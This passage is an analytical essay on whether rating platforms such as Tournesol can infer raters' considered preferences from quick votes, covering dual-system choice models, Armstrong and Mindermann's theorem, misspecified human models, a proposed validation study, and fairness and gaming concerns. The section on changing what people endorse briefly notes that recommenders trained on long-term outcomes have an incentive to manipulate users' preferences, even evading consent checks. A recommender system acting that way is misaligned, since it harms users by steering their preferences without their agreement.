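A rating site has no data on viewing time and usually no record of return visits, so it needs other evidence of impulse. Part of Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's paper suggests where to look, by describing a viewer who chooses from a menu of thumbnails. She scans them in random order and takes the first one that appeals to her impulses. If none does, she picks the one she values most.

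Suppose a rater answers comparisons in the same way. The cat video appeals to her impulses 60% of the time and the mathematics video 10%, but on reflection she always prefers the mathematics. She will pick the cat 57% of the time. The site then shows her similar pairs with plain titles instead of thumbnails, which halves how often each video appeals to her impulses. She now picks the cat 29% of the time. If she had preferred the cat on reflection, the same change would have raised its share from 93% to 96%. The direction of the change shows which video she prefers when impulse has less influence, provided that the plain titles don't also hide something she needs to know.

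The site could use repeated comparisons instead of return visits. If the pull of a clickbait video fades after she has watched it, the site could ask her to compare it with a documentary immediately, after one day and after two. Suppose the clickbait leads by 2 points, then by 0.5, and then trails by 0.25. Its lead fell by 1.5 points on the first day and by half as much on the second. If the daily drop keeps halving, the remaining drops will add up to 0.75 points, and the documentary will end up 1 point ahead.

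The result depends heavily on how we assume the pull fades. The formula that Evans and colleagues use for impatience, with k = 0.5, fits those three answers just as well, and the documentary then ends up 2.5 points ahead. A fourth answer after a week would help to distinguish the two assumptions, because the documentary would lead by 0.98 points if the pull halves each day and by 1.5 under the impatience formula. The site would need many answers to estimate any of these leads precisely, and the estimate would be wrong if raters learned anything new between their answers.

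Confidence reports can identify pairs on which a rater has no settled view, but they won't reveal a temptation she doesn't notice. The nearest equivalent of Shirali's button would be a box she could tick to disown the preference behind her answer. People would often forget to use it, so an unticked box would be weak evidence that the rater endorsed her preference.

The site needs a separate question to detect false beliefs. After a comparison, it could ask whether she thinks the documentary quotes its main source correctly. If she wrongly says yes, her comparison may rest on that mistake, and the model needn't attribute it to impulse.

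Using several criteria would help if impulse affects some of them more than others. Suppose "entertaining and relaxing" counts for twice as much in raters' quick answers to the main question as in their slow ones, while "reliable and not misleading" counts for half as much. The site could then correct other quick answers by changing those two weights. It shouldn't reduce entertainment's weight to zero, because many people still want some entertainment after thinking about it. Raters would also have to judge the criteria separately. Someone in a hurry who likes the cat may move all ten sliders towards it, and the ten answers would then contain little more information than one.

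## Can ratings alone show which judgment is the considered one?

Suppose a rater compares the cat video with the mathematics video many times and picks the cat 70% of the time. She may prefer the cat and pick the mathematics by mistake 30% of the time. She may prefer the mathematics and give in to impulse 70% of the time. Or she may have no settled preference and pick whichever video she is in the mood for, which is more often the cat.

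Collecting more of these ratings won't help, because if her answers are independent, two in a row will agree 58% of the time whichever explanation is right. The two-system models avoid the problem by making an assumption about impulse, for example that its effect on return visits fades quickly. It would be better if a general principle, such as preferring the simplest explanation, could replace these assumptions.

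### Why simplicity doesn't help

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that it can't. They describe a person by a reward function R, which gives the value she puts on each outcome, and a planner p, which turns those values into behaviour. The planner includes all her biases and lapses. A pair (p, R) fits her behaviour π if

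p(R) = π

Their theorem is that for any behaviour π and any reward function R, some planner produces π when given R. The one-line proof is to choose a planner that ignores R and always produces π. A rater who picks the cat video 70% of the time might therefore love mathematics, hate both videos or want nothing at all. Watching her for longer would not settle which, because the theorem assumes the observer already knows what she would do in every situation.

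Nobody would seriously propose a planner that ignores what the person wants. Scientists usually get rid of contrived explanations with Occam's razor, the principle of choosing the simplest one that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. Their argument goes as follows:

1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward function that fit can compute the behaviour from them. The pair therefore can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
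2. Some absurd pairs are hardly more complex than the behaviour. The rater may want nothing and act from pure habit. She may want exactly what she does at every moment and do it perfectly. Or she may hate everything she does and be perfectly self-defeating. Each takes only a few more lines of code than a list of her choices.
3. The absurd pairs are therefore among the simplest that fit.
4. A sensible pair has to contain more. It must say how strong each bias is and when it operates, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

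The last step is a conjecture that Armstrong and Mindermann argue for but don't prove. The result also depends on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible pair has the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a reasonable language, in which operations like "pick the largest" are short.

A related result doesn't depend on the conjecture. Any pair that fits the behaviour has a reversed version, in which all the preferences are reversed and the planner pursues the opposite of what it is given. The reversed pair predicts the same behaviour and is only about two minus signs longer. Simplicity therefore can't even distinguish what a rater wants from what she most wants to avoid.

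People nevertheless judge each other's motives all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we share what they call normative assumptions, about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, which we can't have learned from behaviour alone. In their example, Alice is playing poker with Bob and calls with a hand that loses only if he holds two particular cards. She may want his money and think the odds are good. Or she may be in love with him, want him to win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the cards. Watching her play other hands would probably show which is true, but only if we assume that she wants much the same thing each time and plays sensibly.

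### Models that allow fewer explanations

The theorem allows any planner whatsoever, and most real proposals allow far fewer. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, keeps close to the Bradley–Terry model but adds attention and a default:

log-odds of picking the cat = η + β · Δ

Δ is how much more the rater would favor the cat video on reflection, β is how attentive the rater is, and η is a bias unrelated to the videos' merits, such as the appeal of a thumbnail. A 70% share for the cat video corresponds to log-odds of 0.85. The table shows four combinations of Δ, β and η that produce this value.

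| Explanation | Lead on reflection Δ | Attention β | Default pull η |
|---|---|---|---|
| She prefers the cat and sometimes slips | 0.85 | 1 | 0 |
| She strongly prefers the cat but barely looks | 4 | 0.21 | 0 |
| She prefers the mathematics but gives in to the thumbnail | −2 | 1 | 2.85 |
| She has no preference | 0 | any | 0.85 |

Xing proves that any set of scores can fit the answers, however many pairs she compares, if the defaults can vary from pair to pair. If a designer rules out defaults, the answers show which video scores higher in each pair but not by how much.

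Even when the majority is right in every pair, the usual software can get the order wrong. Suppose that on reflection raters would put a video of a proof first, a lively explainer second and a cat video third. They pick the proof over the explainer 60% of the time. They pick the explainer over the cat 88% of the time, because its advantage is easy to see. The proof's advantage over the cat takes effort to see, so they pick the proof over the cat only 60% of the time. With equal numbers of each comparison, the Bradley–Terry model gives the explainer 1.11 points, the proof 0.98 and the cat 0, so it wrongly ranks the explainer first.

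The percentages do contain a warning sign, because under the Bradley–Terry model a proof that beats the explainer should beat the cat about 92% of the time. Xing looked for such mismatches in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between the answers of two language models. Mismatches made up 4.2% of the variation in the votes, compared with the 2.5% that chance would produce on average (p = 0.008), so no single score per model can fully explain those votes. However, the excess was weaker when ties counted as half a win for each side (p = 0.06), and it could also come from mixing different voters and questions. A platform can use the test to detect that its scores don't fully explain the votes, but the test can't identify the cause.

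A more optimistic result comes from Masatlioglu and Vu (2025), in *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking*. In their model, a person reflects with probability α and then always picks her favourite. Otherwise she picks each option in proportion to its intuitive pull, w. The chance that she picks x from a menu is

P(x) = (1 − α) · w(x) / (sum of w over the menu) + α if x is her favourite there

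They prove that choices from all menus of two and three options are enough to recover her reflective ranking, α and the pulls. Pairs alone are not enough. In the table, our rater reflects 20% of the time, and the third option is a prank video as tempting as the cat, but she would never pick it on reflection.

| | On reflection she prefers the cat | On reflection she prefers the mathematics |
|---|---|---|
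| Pull of the cat : pull of the mathematics | 5 : 3 | 7 : 1 |
| Two videos: cat / mathematics | 70% / 30% | 70% / 30% |
| Three videos: cat / mathematics / prank | 51% / 18% / 31% | 37% / 25% / 37% |

The prank draws some of her intuitive choices away from the cat and the mathematics but none of her reflective ones, so her favourite loses a smaller proportion of its votes. In Masatlioglu and Vu's own example, the option that people choose least often in every pair and every trio is the best one.

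So a site like Tournesol could learn more by sometimes showing three videos instead of two. But what it learned would depend on the model's assumptions, above all that intuitive choices follow those proportions exactly. Masatlioglu and Vu also mention that the same formula describes someone who follows a recommended ranking with probability α and otherwise picks intuitively. The "reflective" ranking the software recovers might then be the recommender's rather than the person's own.

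According to *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (2026), three other models of imperfectly rational choice can each explain the same data in more than one way, even when an analyst has choices from every possible menu. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar point about preferences and beliefs, which behaviour doesn't determine without further restrictions. People's beliefs are easier to work out when their goal is known, as when a player gets 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) therefore warns against treating scores fitted to comparisons as a measure of people's welfare, unless a theory of how people choose justifies it. These results limit the theorem's scope but don't contradict it, because each replaces data with an assumption about psychology.

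### When the assumed psychology is wrong

Suppose the platform assumes that impulse makes our rater pick the cat 35% of the time, whatever she thinks of it. The rest of her answers then favour the cat by 54% to 46%. If the true figure is 45%, the rest actually favour the mathematics by 55% to 45%. A modest error in the model therefore changes the estimate modestly, but enough to reverse the ranking.

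Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether software could learn a person's biases. They simulated twelve kinds of demonstrator moving around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. Some demonstrators planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident or easily tempted, with or without random errors. The software inferred the rewards from 8,000 demonstrations. The researchers then measured how much true reward a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the inferred rewards.

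| What the software assumed or learned | Share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed that demonstrators plan perfectly | 67.0% |
| Assumed random errors, with costly ones rarer | 79.7% |
| Learned the biases from 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned biases and rewards together, starting from near-perfect planning | 86.4% |
| Learned both together, without that starting point | 2.6% |

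When the software wrongly assumed that demonstrators who made random errors were perfect planners, it achieved 8.5%, compared with 90.7% when it allowed for the errors. Learning the biases helped on average, but it required a neural network that planned less accurately than an exact method. For perfect demonstrators, an exact planner with the right assumption reached 98.1%, while the two successful learning methods reached 87% to 89%.

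The version that achieved 2.6% included no assumption that demonstrators pursue rewards rather than avoid them, so it had the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Yet in new grids with the walls moved, it predicted 72% of a perfect demonstrator's moves, compared with 64% for the version that started from near-perfect planning. A platform therefore can't tell which model best captures what raters want by checking which one best predicts their clicks.

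*Human irrationality* (2021) also found, in simulations, that using the wrong model of a person did far more harm than the person's irrationality. Someone short-sighted may walk to a small reward because she can't see the larger one further away. Software built on the assumption that she can see both will infer that the small one is nearly as good.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, examine how accurate the model has to be. They prove that when people choose from a continuous range of actions, an arbitrarily small error in the model can produce a very large error in the inferred rewards. They construct this case by changing the person's behaviour at exactly the points that appear in the data, which is unlikely to happen by accident. But they also prove that if behaviour responds smoothly to rewards (technically, if both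 the true and the assumed behaviour are strongly log-concave in the reward parameters), the expected squared error in the rewards is at most a constant times the error in the model.

In Hong and colleagues' experiments, simulated people navigated grids or landed a spacecraft in the game Lunar Lander while misjudging the physics, undervaluing the future or still learning to play. Ten people also played Lunar Lander, and software inferred where they were trying to land. These players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The model's estimate of the landing site steadily improved as the researchers blended in more of the players' actual behaviour. But a platform has no correct model to blend in. The researchers also assume that enough data would identify the true rewards if the model were right, so they set aside the question that Armstrong and Mindermann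 raise.

### Evidence beyond the ratings

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) acknowledges that behaviour alone is not enough to infer rewards. Its method learns how people behave from cases where their rewards are known, as did the most successful method in Shah and colleagues' experiment. A rating platform has no access to a rater's rewards, but it can collect considered answers for some pairs and use them in much the same way.

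The table shows what each explanation of the 70% rater predicts when the platform collects data beyond ordinary ratings. These predictions depend on the assumption that time and care reduce both slips and impulse.

| Evidence | Prefers the cat, slips | Prefers the mathematics, gives in | No settled preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary repeats | Cat 70% | Cat 70% | Cat 70% |
| Randomly assigned extra time | Cat rises towards 100% | Cat falls below 50% | Still mixed |
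| Bonus for passing a quiz on both videos | Cat rises if she slipped through inattention | Cat falls if attention weakens the impulse | Still mixed |
| Weeks later, which answer does she stand by? | Mostly the cat | Mostly the mathematics | Either, perhaps depending on the wording |

The platform has to assign the extra time at random rather than let raters choose how long to take. It can pay raters for knowing what is in the videos, but not for giving the right opinion, since it doesn't know what that is. Ordinary repeats are still a useful baseline.

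Response times may also help. Xing analysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. People took an average of 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single answer contained almost no information about the size of the difference (0.0001 bits), and its response time contained 0.035 bits. That is still very little, and angles have correct answers, so the experiment doesn't show that response times can reveal a volition.

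Strictly speaking, the theorem applies to all this evidence too, because an answer given after two minutes is also behaviour. A rater might pick the mathematics after two minutes because it looks respectable. The platform can avoid this problem by predicting what raters will answer under stated conditions, which it can check.

### A validation study

Suppose a platform has a method that predicts which quick answers raters would reverse on reflection. It could test the method on 800 randomly chosen raters, excluding any raters or videos used to train it.

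In round one, everyone compares twenty pairs in the usual way. The platform records the method's predictions and publishes its analysis plan before going further. For each rater, it selects one answer that the method predicts she will reverse and one that it predicts she will keep. The two answers should be equally strong on the slider, so that the method can't succeed merely by picking out half-hearted answers.

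In **round two**, two weeks later, everyone compares the two selected pairs again without seeing their earlier answers. A random half, the control group, does this under the usual conditions. The others must spend at least two minutes on each pair, get a neutral fact sheet about both videos, and earn a bonus for passing a short quiz. The platform pays both groups enough to keep dropouts rare and analyses all raters in their assigned group.

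The outcome is the share of answers that cross the midpoint of the slider. A successful method might produce figures like these:

| Share of answers reversed | Control group | Considered group |
|---|---|---|
| Method predicted a reversal | 30% | 45% |
| Method predicted no reversal | 20% | 22% |

Without the control group, the platform might credit the method with the full 45% reversal rate, although 30% of the answers would have changed anyway. Reflection adds 15 percentage points where the method predicted a reversal and 2 points where it didn't, so the method's advantage is 13 points. With 400 raters in each group, the margin of error is about 9 points.

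An advantage close to zero would count against the method, because even if reflection changed many answers, the method would have failed to identify which ones. It would also fail if it predicted reversals equally well in both groups, since it would then only be detecting unstable answers.

In round three, a few weeks later, the platform takes each rater in the considered group who reversed the predicted answer and shows her both of her answers, in random order and without saying which came first. It asks which one she wants the site to use. With the figures above, about 180 raters would take part. If only half of them chose the considered answer, the method would predict what people say after two minutes with a fact sheet but not what they endorse, and the platform shouldn't call its output a volition.

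### Who sets the target?

The study's designers must first decide whether two minutes is long enough, what belongs on the fact sheet, and whether the later endorsement overrides the considered answer. Two platforms could use different fact sheets and get different answers from the same raters without either making a statistical error. Xing's model involves a similar choice, because it defines the lead on reflection by the criterion that the people collecting the ratings want raters to apply.

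Armstrong and Mindermann compare the problem to David Hume's argument that no description of how things are can establish how they ought to be without a further premise. Asking the rater for her best judgment helps, but they point out that such answers vary too. In a 1974 study, people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. If our rater chooses the cat when a friend asks for her best judgment and the mathematics when a teacher asks, the platform can't determine which conversation should count by collecting more of her answers.

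## Should a platform follow the volition or the vote?

Suppose a platform's method has passed the validation study. A rater votes for clickbait over a documentary, and the method gives her a 75% chance of changing her mind on reflection. The platform still has to decide whether to count her vote or the prediction. The argument for counting the prediction has three premises:

1. People endorse their considered judgments more than their hasty ones.
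2. Ratings affect other people, sometimes millions of them.
3. A platform that counts a hasty answer as the rater's opinion misrepresents her.

### Testing the premises

An experiment by Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, which *Recommended Selves* cites, gives the first premise some support. Participants could set time limits on their phones that they could not easily override. Nobody paid them to, but 78% set limits that constrained them and kept them into the final weeks. Their screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. These people chose their plans over their impulses, but the experiment was about time spent on phones, not which video is better. The poster experiment points the other way, since the students who had analysed their reasons were later less satisfied with their choice.

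People can also endorse a considered judgment that contains a shared bias. In *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, Robertson and Salehi (2020) interviewed parents in San Francisco, where families ranked public schools and an algorithm matched children to places. Parents could choose among 72 elementary schools, and many spent a lot of time touring schools and searching disorganised websites. They firmly defended their lists as the best reflection of their child's interests. Yet white, well-off parents acknowledged that their peers strongly favoured a few schools, and these schools often had more white, well-off pupils.

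The second premise is clearly true on Tournesol, which asks raters what it should recommend to others. A rater there is more like a juror than a shopper, and jurors shouldn't go by first impressions. But a court can send jurors back to deliberate, and it doesn't convict based on a prediction of what they would have decided. Scale also multiplies the platform's own mistakes. In the earlier example, a site subtracted 3 points for a shocking thumbnail, which put a clickbait video 1.2 points behind a documentary. If the correct deduction were 1 point, the clickbait video should have led by 0.8, and the site would wrongly demote many videos like it.

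Whether the third premise holds depends on what the platform claims about its scores. A two-second vote accurately records what someone clicked after two seconds, so a site can publish such votes as "first impressions" without misrepresenting anyone, but it misrepresents its raters if it presents the votes as the community's considered opinion. A prediction of a rater's considered judgment can also misrepresent her, because it attributes to her a judgment she never gave.

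Votes are also less ambiguous than viewing data, because a rater who moves a slider has at least answered the question. *Recommended Selves* describes someone who skips one video and watches the next for twelve seconds, and gives six possible explanations, including that he enjoyed it, hated it, or stopped scrolling because his spouse was talking to him.

Even if all three premises are true, they don't show that following volitions makes anyone better off. Khosrowi and Beck (2026) argue in *Like It or Not* that research on recommender systems usually justifies these systems by the preferences they satisfy, but has no coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare are related. Replacing votes with volitions changes which preferences count but doesn't supply that account. A rater's volition about what strangers should watch may have no effect on her own welfare.

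Much also depends on why the platform asks people to rate videos. Tournesol seems to want both to find out which video is better and to let the people affected decide. For the first purpose, ratings are evidence, and a platform should rely on the best evidence. For the second, they are votes, and elections fully count the votes of people who made up their minds in the booth.

### Discounting an answer or replacing it

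The platform can give a hasty answer less weight, or it can count the answer it thinks the rater would have given on reflection. The table shows the results of both methods for the crowd of 100 in which seventy hasty raters mostly picked the clickbait. The last row assumes that on reflection the hasty raters would pick it 10% of the time, like the careful raters.

| Treatment of the 70 hasty answers | Votes for clickbait | Votes for documentary | Clickbait's share |
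|---|---|---|---|
| Full votes | 59 | 41 | 59% |
| A quarter of a vote each | 17 | 30.5 | 36% |
| No votes | 3 | 27 | 10% |
| Replaced by predictions | 10 | 90 | 10% |

The platform gets the same share whether it ignores the hasty answers or replaces them, but it would be claiming different things. If it ignores them, it reports what thirty people think, whereas replacing them means reporting that ninety people favour the documentary, although at least 49 of them voted for the clickbait.

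The platform needs evidence that hasty answers are less informative to justify discounting them. For example, if they differ from considered answers only by random error and have four times the variance, the standard statistical weight for a hasty answer is a quarter of that for a considered one. A discount works poorly against a bias that hasty answers share, because the clickbait stays ahead unless each hasty answer counts for less than 0.57 of a vote.

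To justify replacing a rater's quick answer, the platform needs evidence that its model predicts her considered answer better than the quick one does, and a reason to think she would want the prediction used. The main objection to replacement is paternalism, because the platform counts an answer the rater didn't give. Discounting quick answers instead raises mainly a concern about inequality, since people in a hurry lose influence that they would keep under replacement.

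### Overruling the rater

Paternalism means interfering with someone's choice for her own good without her consent. A defender of volitions can reply that ratings mostly affect other people, so correcting a rating isn't paternalism in this sense. Protecting viewers is a good reason to demote a harmful video. But the platform should then give that as its reason, and not attribute the decision to raters who voted for the video.

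A better reply is that the platform applies the rater's own standards. Fred asks for box A but wants the diamond, which is in box B, so a friend who hands him box B isn't imposing anything on him. However, the friend could tell Fred where the diamond is. A platform can usually ask the rater, and the people in the phone experiment set their own limits.

Asking is also necessary because disapproving of a preference is different from wanting to lose it. Hal Ashton and Matija Franklin, in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, sort preferences by whether people like having them. The videos in this table are new examples of their four types.

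| | She likes the video | She dislikes the video |
|---|---|---|
| She is glad about that | Righteous pleasure: a mathematics proof | Righteous hatred: malicious gossip |
| She wishes she felt otherwise | Guilty pleasure: a cat in a bathtub | Guilty hatred: an exercise class |

Ashton and Franklin point out that someone with a guilty pleasure may not want to be rid of it. They call a wish about one's future preferences a "conative preference." One of them dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out. A viewer who feels the same about mathematics might welcome a site that gradually taught her to enjoy it. The cat lover might not want her tastes changed, and the platform can't tell from her disapproval alone whether she does.

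### Whose theory of error?

Suppose raters favour lectures over cat videos more when they have extra time. If a designer classes the quick votes for cat videos as mistakes of impulse, the software will identify lectures as what people really want. Classing the slow votes for lectures as mistakes caused by a wish to look respectable will produce the opposite result.

The best reply is that counting every vote in full also involves a value judgment. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) argues that no method of combining preferences is value-neutral, since somebody has to choose, for example, what people vote on. That is right, but some value judgments are easier to dispute than others. Users can object to a site that says it promotes educational videos, but when a site says it shows them what they really want, they first have to notice that someone decided what counts as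 a mistake.

*Recommending With, Not For* (2025) describes a similar problem in systems meant for social good, which pursue their designers' idea of the good and are then judged by that same idea. It recommends making users and creators full co-designers. On a rating platform, raters could vote on the rules for correcting errors before they learned which videos would benefit. They could also check that the rules apply evenly. If the rules deduct 3 points from a gossip video for a shocked face on its thumbnail, they should deduct 3 points from a physics lecture for the same thing.

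### People with less time

Suppose sixty raters work long shifts and answer quickly, while forty have free evenings and answer slowly. If a quick answer counts as a quarter of a vote and a slow answer counts as a full vote, the first group has 15 votes and the second has 40, so 60% of the raters have 27% of the influence.

Robertson and Salehi found inequalities like this in San Francisco. Researching schools took time that some families didn't have, and parents without a car had fewer choices because there were few bus routes. Parents also couldn't express every demand through a ranking. A council of African American parents wanted good programmes in their own neighbourhoods, which was not an option on the form. Similarly, a rater who thinks both videos are harmful can't express that with a slider.

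The schools would have stayed heavily segregated even if every child had got their first choice. The school board voted in 2018 to redesign the system. Robertson and Salehi still consider preferences useful, especially among people with similar power and resources. They suggest that families could also weight factors such as distance, vote on the system's rules and deliberate together in public.

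A defender of volitions can reply that leaving hasty answers uncorrected isn't fair either. Haupt (2025) shows mathematically that symmetric noise in a recommender's measurements of preferences makes welfare more unequal between a majority and a minority. Suppose 90% of viewers want popular videos and 10% want niche ones, and a quick answer identifies each viewer's taste correctly 80% of the time. Only 31% of the viewers whose answers suggest a niche taste actually have one. A site that shows each viewer what they most likely want will therefore show everyone popular videos, and the minority will never get what it wants.

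The platform can avoid much of the conflict by giving each rater's hasty answers less weight than her careful ones while keeping her total influence the same. Suppose she has given eight hasty answers and two careful ones. Instead of one vote each, the hasty answers get 0.625 and the careful ones 2.5, which still adds up to ten. If all her answers are hasty, each keeps its full vote, so any bias in them remains. Weights based on reported confidence need the same adjustment, or people who habitually doubt themselves will lose influence to people who never do.

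### Faking thoughtfulness

If slow answers count for more, people will learn to wait before answering. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) notes that some users already try to steer algorithms by rewatching videos to signal interest.

Waiting is a much greater burden for honest raters than for cheats. At two minutes each, 1,000 comparisons would take one person 33 hours. A script running a hundred fake accounts in parallel would finish them in twenty minutes, and it could also drag each slider back and forth to imitate second thoughts. The limit on each rater's influence would reduce the damage, but a bonus for waiting would still favour the fake accounts.

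The platform could keep its signals secret, but raters would then be unable to challenge the weights it gave them. It could also set a quiz on each video, although a language model with the transcript would probably pass. A better defence is to give no individual reward for looking thoughtful. The platform can assign extra time to a random sample of raters, estimate how reflection changes answers to each type of video, and correct everyone's answers accordingly. Raters would then gain nothing by waiting. A dishonest rater could still distort the sample, but only if the platform selected her.

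### Changing what people will endorse

A platform that aims for judgments people later endorse can succeed by changing their preferences. *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021) warns that systems trained for long-term results have an incentive to manipulate preferences. Training them only for short-term results removes that incentive, but the systems can still accidentally change preferences in unwanted ways.

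Suppose the share of a site's viewers who prefer mathematics on reflection rises from 50% to 70% in a year, but only from 50% to 55% in a randomly chosen group that the recommender doesn't influence. The recommender then caused about 15 points of the rise. The platform should also test its predictions on the uninfluenced group, because if it tested them only on people it had influenced, it might mistake its influence for better prediction.

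The comparison can't show whether those 15 points come from education or manipulation. One earlier proposal penalises any change in preferences that random recommendations wouldn't have caused. Ashton and Franklin object that some users welcome the changes a recommender causes. They propose asking users for consent first, much as film classifications warn viewers about a film's contents. They admit that a system could get round this by changing people's preferences about their preferences, though nobody knows how easy that would be.

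*Recommended Selves* adds that recommendations can help people understand themselves. It cites the BBC journalist Ellie House, who realised she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept suggesting content with lesbian or bisexual themes. If a site had frozen her preferences to protect her from manipulation, it might have prevented a change she welcomed.

### Asking the rater

The simplest way to let the rater decide whether to change her answer is to ask her again later. The platform needs to ask only when its model predicts that she will reverse her answer and the change could affect a ranking. But people with free time are more likely to reply, and if only they get to correct their answers, the scores will mostly reflect their second thoughts.

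A platform could also prompt people to reflect before they answer. In a Delft master's thesis, *Understanding Users' Contextual Factors and Personal Values for Watching YouTube Videos*, Zhang (2024) designed a 50-minute online exercise for people to do on their own. Participants uploaded their YouTube history, guessed what they had watched most and when, and compared their guesses with charts. They then reconstructed one day of the previous week and judged five videos against their reasons for watching them. Most questions required answers of at least 20 to 40 words.

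Twenty people finished, six dropped out and five failed attention checks. Their answers mentioned knowledge 49 times and entertainment 40 times. Some were surprised by their own habits. One participant's data suggested they were more distracted at work than they had expected, and another noticed that they watched videos when they would have been better off sleeping.

Zhang concludes that the exercise collected deep feedback, but the study had no comparison group and didn't test whether reflection changed anyone's ratings or improved their recommendations. The people who classified the answers agreed on only 33.1% of the values in the first five sets before they discussed their differences. Zhang names fatigue as a limitation, and few volunteers would spend fifty minutes on the exercise before comparing two videos.

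Barua and colleagues used much shorter prompts. With their browser extension for YouTube Shorts, someone who has watched several gaming clips and then disliked one might be asked whether she wants to avoid gaming videos. The extension then adds and removes videos and simulates viewing behaviour to steer YouTube's algorithm. In a ten-day trial with 15 participants, they compared it with a version that people had to adjust on their own initiative.

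| | With prompts | Without prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Preference refinements per person | 11.50 | 0.14 |
| Share of the feed that people wanted to see | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of watch time spent on wanted videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |

Participants found the two versions about equally easy to use. But Barua and colleagues attribute the better feeds largely to the simulated viewing, which ran automatically in one version but had to be started by hand in the other, where people rarely used it. The trial therefore suggests that prompts keep people involved, but it is much weaker evidence on whether reflection improved their judgments.

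The platform can also show the rater its inference and ask her to approve it. In Ashton and Franklin's example, a system concludes that someone likes 1970s musicals. If she says this is wrong, the system treats her viewing as an anomaly. But people may approve whatever they see, as many did when researchers secretly reversed their moral opinions. A platform could measure this effect by asking a random half of its raters the same question without showing them the inference. If 80% approve the inference when they see it but only 60% give the same answer unprompted, suggestion probably accounts for the 20-point difference.

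A platform should also tell users what its inferences about them are based on. *Recommended Selves* gives the hypothetical example of Farah, a progressive Muslim whose feed is full of content for conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she behaves like a conservative and starts avoiding her relatives, but the site chose the content based only on her neighbourhood.

Finally, people can say in advance how they want a site to guide them. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) found that the news feeds young adults chose for themselves resembled an engagement-maximising feed less than randomly generated feeds did. Their feeds still contained a similar amount of content that cut across political lines, so choosing for themselves didn't limit them to people who agreed with them.

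Many people need help to say what they want. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 400 people to describe their ideal feed on the social network Bluesky. A language model then interviewed some of them about the feed's purpose and cases they had overlooked, such as how much sarcasm to allow in a humorous feed. Of those interviewed, 48% preferred the feed from the interview, 29% preferred the one from their first description and 23% were neutral. The others revised their descriptions alone with similar written instructions, and their preferences split almost evenly. A second attempt was apparently not enough without specific questions.

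Some wishes are hard to put into words even with help. Participants in *Bonsai* (2025) sometimes struggled to describe the feeds they wanted in plain language, and some wanted to give examples of posts instead. A rating site could let a rater mark a few of her past answers as examples of her best judgment.

People could also choose between ready-made algorithms, including ones from outside organisations. In *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, Schleef (2026) measured people's preferences and then gave them recommendations from different algorithms. Participants picked options with a higher expected value when the algorithm served only their interests. To benefit from a choice of algorithms, people would have to recognise the one that serves only their interests.

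Many users ignore all such controls, which leaves the platform with only their quick votes. It can discount those votes under a published rule that applies to everyone, but a rater who never replied hasn't agreed to have a model's prediction counted as her vote.
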